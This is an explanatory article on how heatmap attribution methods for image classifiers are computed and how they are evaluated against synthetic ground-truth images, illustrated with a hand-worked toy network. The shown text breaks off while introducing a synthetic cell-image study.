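# How Heatmap Explanations of Image Classifiers Fail When the Right Answer Is Known, and How to Use Them for Fine Detail

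## What is a heatmap explanation, and how do the common methods compute one?

A heatmap explanation is an array of numbers, one for each pixel of an image, meant to show how much each pixel mattered to one output of a trained neural network. If a classifier labels a photograph "gazelle", the explanation is displayed as a second picture that is bright where the numbers are large. Developers use these pictures to see whether a network responds to the animal or to the grass behind it, and builders of medical systems hope that doctors can use them to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. The methods that produce heatmaps are called post-hoc because they are applied after training and don't change the network.

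There are about a dozen such methods, nearly all published between 2013 and 2017, and they disagree both in theory and on real test data. Some of the disagreement arises because some methods are better than others, but much of it arises because "mattered" has two meanings. A pixel can matter because a small change to it would change the output, or because it contributes part of the current output. The same pixel can score high in the first sense and zero in the second, which a short calculation can show once we have named the parts of the network.

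### The network and its score

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one number per class, the class score, written S below. It predicts the class with the highest score. A final softmax step usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, but most heatmaps explain the raw score from before this step. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives the reason for a related visualisation, which is that the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall.

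Layers of units connect the pixels to the scores. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values below it, adds a constant called the bias, and usually applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A convolution layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. The resulting grid of outputs, called a feature map, has high values wherever the pattern in the weights occurs.

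Here is a network small enough to do by hand, with three inputs a, b and c in place of pixels, two ReLU units and no biases:

h1 = ReLU(2a − b)

h2 = ReLU(b − c)

S = 2·h1 − h2

At the input (a, b, c) = (1, 1, 0), both units have the value 1, so S = 2 − 1 = 1. We want to know how much a, b and c each mattered to this value of S.

### How the score would change

The oldest answer is the derivative. Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where the size of each weight plainly measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives:

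Gᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

A gradient map, which some software lists as "Saliency", is an array of the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. A large entry means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. One backward pass computes all the derivatives, using the same backpropagation that trains the network.

In the example, a affects the score only through h1, so its derivative is 2 × 2 = 4. Input b affects the score through both h1 and h2, so its derivative is 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3. Input c affects it only through h2, so its derivative is (−1) × (−1) = 1. The gradient is therefore (4, −3, 1). As a check on c's derivative, raising c from 0 to 0.1 lowers h2 to 0.9 and raises the score to 1.1.

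For a colour image, the gradient has three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel, which must be combined into a single value. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, add the three with their signs. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, try ten ways of combining them. The same method can therefore produce different heatmaps for the same network and image.

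Gradient maps of real images look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative itself jitters. They moved an image along a path so short that a person could not tell its two ends apart. The network classified every image on the path correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed markedly along the way. If the value at any one point is partly accident, an average over the neighbourhood should mean more, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times and averages the gradient maps:

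SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ Gᵢ(x + noiseₖ)

Smilkov and colleagues recommend Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 has little effect on the toy network because both units are far from their thresholds, and the average is about (3.95, −2.97, 1.00). Smilkov and colleagues present the jitter explanation as a conjecture. The speckle could instead mark scattered pixels that the network really depends on, in which case smoothing would discard information.

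The derivative has another weakness, called saturation, that averaging does not help with. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although x is the only input and all of the output is due to it. The gradient is correct, since a small change to x would not change the output, but it does not show where the output of 1 came from.

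### How the score divides among the pixels

That second question is about contribution, as opposed to sensitivity. In a linear model the two differ by one factor: the sensitivity of the score to pixel i is wᵢ, and the contribution of pixel i is wᵢxᵢ, the term it actually adds to the sum. A pixel with a huge weight and the value zero has high sensitivity and contributes nothing. For a deep network the simplest way to carry this over is to multiply:

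input×gradientᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

In the example, the product is (1×4, 1×(−3), 0×1) = (4, −3, 0). Input c now gets 0, and the three numbers add up to the score, 1. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate can be far off. Setting a to zero in the toy network reduces h1 to zero, so the score falls from 1 to −1, a drop of 2 rather than the estimated 4.

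Bias terms can make input×gradient scores jump when the input barely changes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows this with a single unit, ReLU(x − 10). At x = 10.01 the output is 0.01, but input×gradient assigns 10.01 to x and −10 to the bias. When x is just below 10, it assigns zero to x.

**Integrated Gradients** deals with both problems by looking at more than one point. The user picks a reference input x′ that stands for "no signal", often an all-black image. The method then walks in a straight line from x′ to the real image x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each pixel has moved:

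IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the flat function above, with reference 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the walk and 0 over the second. Its average of ½ times the distance of 2 gives x the full credit of 1. This is an instance of a general property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness: the entries always add up to S(x) − S(x′). In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and completeness supplies a handy check. If the total misses the difference in scores by more than about 5%, take more steps. On the toy network with an all-zero reference, the gradient is the same all along the walk, and the result is (4, −3, 0) again. (With an all-ones reference it would be (0, 0, −1), so the choice of reference is no formality.)

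**DeepLIFT**, from the 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, also needs a reference input but gets by with one backward pass. It runs the network on the reference as well as on the image and records for every unit the difference Δ between its two values. For each connection it then computes a multiplier, which is a derivative over a finite step. Through a weighted sum the multiplier is just the weight. Through a ReLU or another function of one input, the Rescale rule sets it to

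m = Δoutput / Δinput

and multipliers chain together from layer to layer as derivatives do. A pixel's contribution is its own Δ times its total multiplier, and the contributions add up to the difference in score. (When Δinput is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative instead, to avoid dividing by almost nothing.) In the toy network with an all-zero reference, each ReLU goes from 0 to 1 while its input goes from 0 to 1, so both multipliers are 1 and the answer is once more (4, −3, 0).

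DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is equivalent to input×gradient in the toy network, which has no biases and an all-zero reference, but not in general. For the unit ReLU(x − 10) with reference 0 and input x = 10.01, DeepLIFT assigns the input 0.01, which equals the output, while input×gradient assigns it 10.01. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) is therefore too broad when it states the equivalence without qualification.

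**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, drops the derivative and treats the score as a quantity to hand back down through the network. The output unit starts with "relevance" equal to the score. Each unit j then splits its relevance Rⱼ among the units i that feed it, in proportion to what each of them sent up in the forward pass. If zᵢ is the value of unit i, wᵢⱼ the weight of the connection and zⱼ the total that arrived at j, bias included, the epsilon rule is

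Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ

where ε is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero. ReLUs pass relevance straight through. A larger ε soaks up relevance wherever the inputs to a unit are weak or contradict each other, as Nielsen and colleagues note, and leaves a sparser map.

In the example, with ε negligible, the score of 1 is the sum of 2 from h1 and −1 from h2, so h1 receives relevance 2 and h2 receives −1. Inside h1, the total of 1 is the sum of 2 from a and −1 from b, so a gets 2 × 2 = 4 and b gets −1 × 2 = −2. Inside h2, the whole total comes from b, which gets another −1. The result is (4, −3, 0), the same as input×gradient. The 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues proves that the two methods agree in any network with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, provided that the biases are included in the denominators and ε goes to zero. The value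 of each middle unit appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator, so it cancels, leaving the input times a product of weights, which is the gradient.

LRP only becomes a different method under its other main rule, which many authors call z+ and Arras and colleagues list as the α1β0 rule. It counts positive contributions alone:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ (zᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / (Σₖ(zₖwₖⱼ)⁺ + bⱼ⁺) ] · Rⱼ

Here (·)⁺ means "replace a negative number with zero". In the example, h2 lowered the score, so it gets zero and h1 gets the whole 1. Within h1, b's contribution was also negative, so b gets zero and a gets the whole 1. The result is (1, 0, 0), which still adds up to the score but gives b zero, even though removing b would raise the score from 1 to 4.

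The **SHAP** methods are named after the Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cost sharing. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that pixel is switched from its reference value to its real value, taken over all possible orders of switching the pixels one at a time. In the toy network with an all-zero reference, switching a on first adds 4 and switching it on after b adds 2, so a gets 3. The same calculation gives −2 for b and 0 for c. The result, (3, −2, 0), is another division of the same score, and it also adds up to 1.

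Nobody can compute the Shapley value exactly for an image. As Sundararajan and colleagues point out, a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which gives 10,000 factorial orders, and a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Tjoa and Guan use two variants that need far less computation, both from Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods. GradientSHAP draws a reference at random from a set, adds a little noise to the image, picks a random point on the line between the two, and multiplies the gradient there by the difference between image and reference. It averages the products over many draws. DeepLiftSHAP runs DeepLIFT against each reference in the set and averages the maps. With a single all-zero reference and no noise, GradientSHAP converges to Integrated Gradients and DeepLiftSHAP is the same as DeepLIFT, so both give (4, −3, 0) in the example, whereas the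 Shapley value is (3, −2, 0).

There may be no single correct way to divide credit among the inputs. If a function returns the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3 with both reference values at zero, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule give all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Shrikumar and colleagues regard the all-or-nothing answer as misleading, and their 2017 paper adds another rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and comes closer to the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

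They have a stronger objection to DeepLIFT and LRP. Because these methods assign credit layer by layer, they can give different maps for two networks that compute exactly the same function with different internal wiring. Integrated Gradients depends only on the function, so it gives both networks the same map. Sensitivity to the wiring is a defect for someone who wants to know how the output depends on the image, but it seems more like an advantage for someone who wants to know what happened inside a particular network.

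### What excited the class

The remaining methods began as ways to find the part of an image that activates a given unit or class. They don't divide the score, and their values don't add up to any particular total.

Deconvnet is the earliest. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, designed it to reveal the input patterns that excite individual feature maps inside a network. It sends a signal from the chosen unit back to the image, much as backpropagation does, and differs from it only at the ReLUs. Write x for the value that entered a ReLU in the forward pass and R for the signal that arrives from above on the way back:

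- the ordinary gradient passes R on if x was positive, and otherwise passes on zero;
- Deconvnet passes R on if R is positive, whatever x was;
- Guided Backpropagation passes R on only if x and R are both positive.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, proposed Guided Backpropagation, which combines the other two methods. It discards negative signals because they belong to units that lower the activation under study, and the researchers wanted to show what raises it. The resulting pictures are sharper. A 2021 review, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, attributes this to fewer pixels keeping a high value. But the result is no longer the derivative of any function, and Springenberg and colleagues call it an "imputed version" of the gradient.

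In the toy network, the signals that reach the two ReLUs are 2 for h1 and −1 for h2. Guided Backpropagation sets the −1 to zero. From h1, input a receives 2 × 2 = 4 and b receives 2 × (−1) = −2, while c receives nothing because it connects only to h2. The result is (4, −2, 0). Guided Backpropagation keeps the −2 because there is no ReLU between the first weights and the input. Deconvnet gives the same result here because both units were active. The two methods would differ at an inactive unit, where Deconvnet still passes a positive signal back.

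**Grad-CAM**, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, stops before it reaches the pixels. It takes the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolution layer, which still keep a rough layout of the image, and gives each map a weight αₖ equal to the average derivative of the score over all positions in that map. Then it adds the maps up and keeps the positive part:

H = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ )

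The result is a class activation map, a coarse grid that software stretches to the size of the image by interpolation. Arras and colleagues describe it as closely related to input×gradient, computed at the last convolution layer with the gradient first averaged over positions. If we treat h1 and h2 as two feature maps of one cell each, their weights are 2 and −1, and H = ReLU(2×1 − 1×1) = 1. Stretched over the three inputs, this gives (1, 1, 1), which shows only that something in this region supports the class. To recover detail, Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the stretched map, pixel by pixel, by the result of Guided Backpropagation. In the example, this gives back (4, −2, 0).

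### One score, several answers

The table collects the results for the input (1, 1, 0), with an all-zero reference wherever a method needs one.

| Method | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 4 | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| Input×gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (Rescale), LRP epsilon (ε near 0) | 4 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| LRP z+ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deconvnet, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
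| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Exact Shapley value | 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The gradient, input×gradient, Guided Backpropagation and LRP z+ give four different explanations of the same network with two hidden units, even though all four are computed correctly. The gradient assigns c a value of 1 because a small change in c would change the score. Input×gradient assigns it 0 because c adds nothing to the score at its present value. Most rows of the table show b as strong evidence against the class, but LRP z+ leaves it blank. A reader who sees only the heatmap, and not which method produced it, cannot tell which of these meanings applies.

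None of these numbers was designed to outline an object, either. Simonyan and colleagues warned at the start that a gradient map might pick out only the most discriminative part of an object, the part that distinguishes its class from the others. To get the whole object, they used the map as a seed and filled in the rest with a separate colour-segmentation program.

All of these methods were defined when image classifiers were convolutional networks with ReLUs. Many of the image networks used in 2025 and 2026 are transformers, which split the image into patches, relate the patches through attention layers, and mostly use smoother activation functions. The gradient map, input×gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP need only derivatives, so they run on transformers unchanged. DeepLIFT and LRP need a rule for every type of layer, so they require a new one for attention.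 Grad-CAM needs units that lie on a grid, which the patches can provide. Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation modify the backward pass only at ReLUs, so in a network without ReLUs both reduce to the plain gradient.

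## How can a heatmap be checked against a known answer?

Someone who finds a heatmap convincing has compared it with their own idea of what the network should use. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tumour classifier whose positive training images all happen to carry a small cross at the bottom. The network learns to detect the cross, so a heatmap that marks the cross is correct, but most users would call it bad.

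To judge a heatmap fairly, a tester has to know beforehand which pixels matter, and real photographs don't come with that information. Researchers therefore build the images, the network, or both in a way that determines the answer. The several ways of doing this don't all establish the same kind of answer.

### Making the answer known

The simplest way is to add the class-defining feature to each image and record its position. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, generate grey-scale images of 64 by 64 pixels with a noisy background and add a tetromino, a shape made of four square blocks. In their easiest task, images of one class have a T near the top left corner and images of the other have an L near the bottom right. Each image contains only one shape, but the ground-truth mask includes the pixels under both positions, because an empty top left corner identifies the class just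 as well as an L does.

Recorded positions can be inexact. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tests heatmaps for a detector of AI-made product photographs. Its masks mark the region that an editing tool was supposed to change. When the researchers compared the pixels before and after editing, they found that a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the mask for one generator, compared with 1.14% and 0.19% for two others.

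A tester can also plant a cue and relabel the data so that only the cue predicts the label. For example, the tester can label each photograph in any collection 0 or 1 by coin toss, then paste a small yellow square into the corner of every image labelled 1. A network that then gets 99 out of 100 new images right must be using the corner, because nothing else predicts the label. The relabelling is essential because if the tester added the square to pictures of dogs and kept the label "dog", the network could use the square, the dog, or both. An online catalogue of evaluation measures by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists such planted triggers among the standard constructions.

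Another approach is to remove a part of the image and measure what happens to the output:

g = f(x) − f(x without the part)

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) builds on a version of this designed for FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds with interchangeable beaks, wings and other parts. The program redraws a bird without its wings, showing the background behind them. If the class score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the importance of the wings is 0.6. The training images include birds with missing parts, because otherwise the score might change just because the picture is unfamiliar to the network.

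The formula is exact, but it is one of several conventions for measuring importance. In the toy network at the input (1, 1, 0), setting each input to zero in turn gives g = (2, −3, 0), whereas Integrated Gradients gave (4, −3, 0) and the Shapley value (3, −2, 0). Removal measures what each part adds when all the other parts are present. If a beak and a pair of wings are each enough to identify a bird, removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so both get an importance of zero.

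A tester can also change the network's connections, rather than the image, so that some pixels cannot affect the output. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced a test of this kind called DiFull, and Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) extended it to more networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. They make a two-by-two grid of photographs, each of which the network classifies with at least 99% confidence. In an older grid test, the network processes the whole grid, and the heatmap's score is the share of its positive values that fall in the cell of the class being explained. A uniform map would score a quarter. But if two cells show different breeds of dog, fur in one cell can raise the network's output for the other breed, so a map that marks both cells may be right.

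DiFull removes the doubt by passing each photograph through the convolution layers separately and giving it its own classification stage, with all connections from other cells set to zero. Any value that a heatmap assigns to another cell is then an error. This is stricter than covering the other cells with grey, because a grey patch's outline and position can still influence the output. Rao and colleagues also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class. In their example, Grad-CAM marks a butterfly in the bottom right corner even though it could not have affected the score. This can happen because Grad-CAM applies a single weight for each feature map at every position, including positions where the derivative is zero.

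DiFull shows which pixels cannot matter, but not which pixels inside the permitted cell do. Rao and colleagues also concede that typical networks are not wired this way, and they add a variant in which neighbouring cells stay partly connected.

Finally, the tester can start from a function whose contributions are easy to calculate. For the weighted sum 0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.125x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), measured from zero, the contributions are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. In more complicated functions, the weights alone don't determine the contributions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use a function with the same weights but replace each x with sin(πx/2), and divide the range of each input into 100 steps. Lowering x₁ by one step near the bottom of its range changes the sum over a hundred times more than lowering it by one step from the top, although its weight is 0.5 in both places. A network trained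 on the function's outputs may also have learned something slightly different from the function. For both reasons, the researchers apply the removal formula to the trained network, but lower each input by one step instead of removing it.

### What the data make informative, and what the model uses

The mask under a tetromino records which pixels carry information about the class. The difference g records which parts changed the output of one trained network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues separate these two notions of ground truth and want heatmaps to match the behaviour of the model, even when the model relies on a cue that it shouldn't. (Human annotations are a weaker standard than either. DFKI classes agreement with them as plausibility, and reserves the word fidelity for cases where the data allow only one reason for the label.)

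When a network makes a mistake, a heatmap can be right by one notion and wrong by the other. Arras and colleagues, whose test images show geometric objects on a grey surface, gave a network a question about the colour of a small yellow ball, and its output was "brown". Every heatmap for this answer scored 0.0 against the mask of the ball. Arras and colleagues conclude that the network had used a small brown cylinder nearby, so the maps that marked the cylinder were probably right about the network. Tests based on data masks therefore usually leave out misclassified images, and DFKI passes on a recommendation to leave out unconfident predictions too. The removal formula doesn't need such a filter, because g is defined for wrong predictions too.

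Leaving out misclassified images solves only part of the problem, because a network can classify an image correctly while ignoring most of the mask. For example, it could tell a T at the top left from an L at the bottom right using a few pixels from one block. A heatmap that marks only those pixels describes the network correctly but misses nearly all of the mask. Clark and colleagues accept that such a model is as correct as one that uses the full shape. The network may also use pixels outside the mask, such as the objects' shadows in the images of Arras and colleagues.

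Carefully controlling the background answers part of the objection. Domeniconi and colleagues use crowded *Where's Waldo?* pages as backgrounds and draw six kinds of shape on them. Every class has the same distribution of backgrounds, and the training and test images use different pages. The networks reach about 99% accuracy, so they must be using the shapes to identify the class. Domeniconi and colleagues then assume that the regions the networks use coincide with the masks, but controlling the background doesn't establish this. A network could recognise a filled square by its corners alone, and it finds a corner by comparing pixels on both sides of the edge, including some just outside the mask.

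To check whether the object masks were a fair standard, Arras and colleagues repeated their test with just the questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object's surface. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02, so the masks seem to have been a fair standard for the other questions too. The result doesn't show how much of the surface the network used.

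Another option is to use a score that penalizes only false positives, which are pixels marked outside the mask. The heatmap then isn't penalized when the network uses only part of the shape, but the score also ignores missed pixels. This makes it a poor choice for anyone who wants fine detail. A dermatologist may need the whole border of a mole, for example, but a heatmap that marked a single pixel in the middle would get a perfect score.

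Interventions on the model avoid the objection, since they measure what this network uses and make no assumption about the mask. But their results are coarse because they give a single value for each removed part, so every pixel of a wing gets the same g. No construction described so far gives an uncontested value for each pixel of a realistic image.

### From two arrays to one number

Once the tester has a mask, they need a rule for comparing it with the heatmap. Suppose an image is a single row of five pixels, the mask covers pixels 2 and 3, and the heatmap is (0, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0).

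- The pointing game asks whether the pixel with the highest value lies inside the mask. Pixel 2 does, so this is a hit.
- Relevance mass accuracy is the sum of the values inside the mask divided by the sum of all values: (0.5 + 0.1) / 1 = 0.6.
- Relevance rank accuracy takes the K highest pixels, where K is the size of the mask, and gives the fraction that lies inside it. The two highest pixels are 2 and 4, and one of them is inside, so the score is 0.5.
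- Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the map into a set of marked pixels by means of a threshold. It then divides the number of pixels in both the set and the mask by the number in at least one of them. At a threshold of 0.3 the set is pixels 2 and 4, and the score is 1/3.
- Earth mover's distance treats the map and the mask as two heaps of sand of equal weight, and measures the least work (amount times distance) needed to turn one into the other. The mask becomes (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), so 0.4 has to move one place, from pixel 4 to pixel 3. Clark and colleagues divide the work by the largest distance between any two pixels and subtract the result from 1, which gives 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.9.

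One map therefore scores anything from 1/3 to 0.9, or simply "hit". The differences matter more when they change the order of two maps. Compare it with a map that puts everything on pixel 2, and so marks nothing outside the mask:

| Score | (0, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | hit |
| Mass accuracy | 0.6 | 1 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 or 1, depending on how ties are broken |
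| IoU, threshold 0.3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Earth mover's score | 0.9 | 0.875 |

Earth mover's distance gives a better score to the map with 40% of its values in the wrong place, because the other map leaves pixel 3 empty and half of the total value must be moved there. But it is the only score here that depends on how far away an error is. If the stray 0.4 had landed on pixel 5, the earth mover's score would drop to 0.8 and the other scores would not change.

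The older scores have known weaknesses. On ordinary photographs, a method that always points to the centre of the picture does well in the pointing game, and IoU rewards a map for covering the whole object even if the network used only part of it. Arras and colleagues devised mass and rank accuracy so that a map would not have to cover the whole object. A few pixels with very high values can strongly affect mass accuracy but not rank accuracy, which depends only on the order of the pixel values.

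Rank accuracy can still penalise a map for leaving part of the mask blank. It always counts the K highest-ranked pixels, so if the network uses only three pixels of a 400-pixel mask, the other 397 places go to whichever pixels rank next, inside the mask or not. Clark and colleagues later adopted mass accuracy because it never penalises a map for leaving part of the mask blank.

### Choices made before the score

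A colour image gives three values per pixel, which must be combined into one before the heatmap can be scored. The way they are combined can change the score even when the network and the derivatives stay the same. Suppose the derivatives for red, green and blue are (1, 1, 1) at a pixel inside the mask and (3, −3, 0) at a pixel outside it. Adding them gives 3 inside and 0 outside, so mass accuracy is perfect. Taking the largest absolute value gives 1 and 3, which lowers mass accuracy to 0.25. Summing the squares gives 3 and 18, for a mass accuracy of 0.14.

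Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of pooling the channels and reported the best result for each method and score. Pooling by squares generally gave the highest mass accuracy, while the largest absolute value gave the highest rank accuracy. Squaring shifts weight towards the strongest pixels, so it helps when those are already in the right place. The reported results show how well each method can do with the best pooling, but Arras and colleagues point out that users don't normally have a mask to tune against. Someone with a new photograph would have to guess which pooling to use.

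Mass accuracy also depends on how negative values are handled. If the map is (4, −3, 0) and only the first input is in the mask, the signed values give a mass accuracy of 4/1 = 4, which can't be read as a fraction of the total. Keeping only positive values, as Rao and colleagues do, gives 1. Using absolute values, as Clark and colleagues do, gives 4/7, or about 0.57, because evidence against the class counts as a false positive.

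Thresholds have less predictable effects. For the five-pixel map above, IoU is 2/3 at a threshold of 0.05, 1/3 at 0.3 and 1/2 at 0.45. Tjoa and Guan replace the single threshold with five bands of values, which reduces the problem, but the boundaries between bands must still be chosen.

### Maps that ignore the network

A score means little until we know what a worthless map would get. In the five-pixel example, a map with 0.2 at every pixel has a mass accuracy of 0.4, which is just the fraction of the image that the mask covers. Its earth mover's score is 0.775, and someone who saw only that score might think the map was a fairly good explanation.

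Heatmaps should be compared with a stronger baseline than random maps, such as an edge filter, which is a fixed formula that brightens pixels where the image changes sharply. An edge filter involves no trained network, but it will find the class-defining object if that object is the sharpest thing in the picture. Clark and colleagues compared sixteen explanation methods with random values, the image itself, and two edge filters, Sobel and Laplace. When the tetrominoes appeared at random positions and angles on a smooth, cloudy background, the Laplace filter beat nearly all sixteen methods. It also did so in a task where the class depended on whether the two shapes had the same sign.

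Clark and colleagues advise some caution about the randomly placed shapes, which had to be very conspicuous before all the networks could learn the task. But conspicuous objects are common in tests of heatmaps, and the result shows that a high score on such images may owe nothing to the network. (Their definition of importance also excludes suppressors, background pixels that help a model cancel noise but say nothing about the class by themselves.)

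Kuturin and colleagues accept a heatmap only if deleting what it highlights changes the detector's output more than deleting what the best trivial map highlights, and the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference is above zero. Their trivial maps are random noise, a blob in the centre, and an edge map. Where their 368 edited images share a background, they calculate the interval by resampling whole scenes, because two edits of one photograph are not independent.

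On the final detector, twelve of seventeen maps beat the random one for edited photographs, and eight did for fully generated ones. The centre and edge maps did not. On an earlier detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no map measurably beat noise. The methods may still work, because a heatmap can't explain a detector's reaction to an edit if the detector didn't react.

The same experiment shows why agreement with a mask is not enough. The map with the best per-pixel agreement with the edited region scored only about as well as the centre blob, which cannot depend on the detector. The deletion test separated the two. Kuturin and colleagues treat beating a trivial map as a necessary condition for a good explanation, and they don't claim to have shown that any of their maps is faithful.

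### Scores that need no mask

Deletion tests are popular because they work on ordinary photographs. One common score, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average drop in the classifier's output as the tester removes regions in the order the heatmap ranks them. It is hard to choose what should replace the removed pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reviews this problem in a case study of breast MRI.

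According to this 2026 study, the results depend on the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the true one. Replacing the pieces with a fixed value can distort the results because the network may respond to that value.

Average Drop works the other way round and keeps what the map highlights. The tester scales the heatmap M to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies the image by it pixel by pixel, and measures how much confidence the network loses:

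Average Drop = max(0, f(x) − f(x·M)) / f(x)

Lower values are better. (Domeniconi and colleagues print f(x·M) in the denominator, but the value could then exceed 1, which would distort the composite score below.) The measure is flawed because a map with 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect 0.

A metric called ADCC was meant to close this loophole. It is the harmonic mean of three quantities: one minus Average Drop; one minus complexity, where complexity is the map's average value; and coherency, the correlation between the map and a second map computed from the masked image. The harmonic mean is low if any of the three is low. The all-ones map has complexity 1, so its ADCC is zero.

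Domeniconi and colleagues found a map that gets through anyway. It is 0.5 everywhere, except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying a photograph by 0.5 makes it darker, but a network can often still recognise it. If Average Drop is 0.1, say, and the second map is the same as the first, then

ADCC = 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) ≈ 0.73

which is a respectable score for a map that contains no information. They tested this map, a random map and a nearly all-ones map on 1,000 photographs and four networks, two of them convolutional networks from the 2010s and two more recent designs. The half-grey map got values of Average Drop and ADCC comparable with those of real methods.

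ROAD (Remove and Debias), from 2022, did reject the trivial maps. It removes pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, and fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels so that the filling is harder to detect. The score is the difference in confidence between the two orders, averaged here over removals of 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the pixels. With a good map, confidence falls quickly when the most important pixels are removed first and slowly when the least important are. In the half-grey map, almost all pixels are tied in importance, so both orders are equally arbitrary and the difference is close to zero.

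But ROAD depends only on the pixels' ranking by heatmap value. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value of one heatmap to the power 1/8, which turns 0.01 into 0.56 and covers the picture in colour. The ROAD score stayed at 0.71. Their own metric, ARCC, which replaces the Average Drop term in ADCC with ROAD, fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

To find out which metric to trust, they went back to images with a known answer. They ran ten explanation methods on their *Where's Waldo?* shapes and measured how well each metric correlated with the cosine similarity between heatmap and mask. ARCC had the highest correlation. On FunnyBirds, with importance scores based on removing parts, ARCC and ROAD were tied within the margin of error. Average Drop had the lowest correlation on both datasets.

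The evidence against Average Drop looks solid, since it fails in theory, on trivial maps and on both sets of known answers. The evidence for ARCC over ROAD is weaker. Cosine similarity with a small mask gives compact maps higher scores, and ARCC includes a term that rewards compactness, which may explain some of its lead on the shapes. That term would also lower the score of a correct map for a network that uses most of the image.

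The study's trivial maps also did not include a fixed blob at the centre of the image. Such a map is compact, and its coherency is a perfect 1 because it never changes. It should also get a positive ROAD score on photographs with the object in the middle, because removing the centre first should reduce the network's performance more than removing the edges first. Whether ARCC would reject such a map is still untested.

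## What did the synthetic cell images show?

Most of the masks described so far mark each pixel only as relevant or irrelevant. Tjoa and Guan wanted a finer division, because a heatmap can show where an object is without showing which part of it identifies the class. They wrote a program that draws cells and labels both the cell and the part that identifies its class, and they compared eight methods on the drawings. The study came out as a preprint in 2020 and in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* in 2022, and its networks are older still, so its scores are out of date. It also ends with advice on which methods to use for edges and small features, but that advice depends on several choices in the experiment.

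### The cells and their masks

Nine of the ten classes contain one cell each, and the tenth contains none:

- a circular cell that is plain, has a bar across it, or has a plus sign on it (three classes);
- a rectangular cell whose border has one of three dominant colours (three classes);
- a circular cell with one, three or eight tails (three classes);
- background only.

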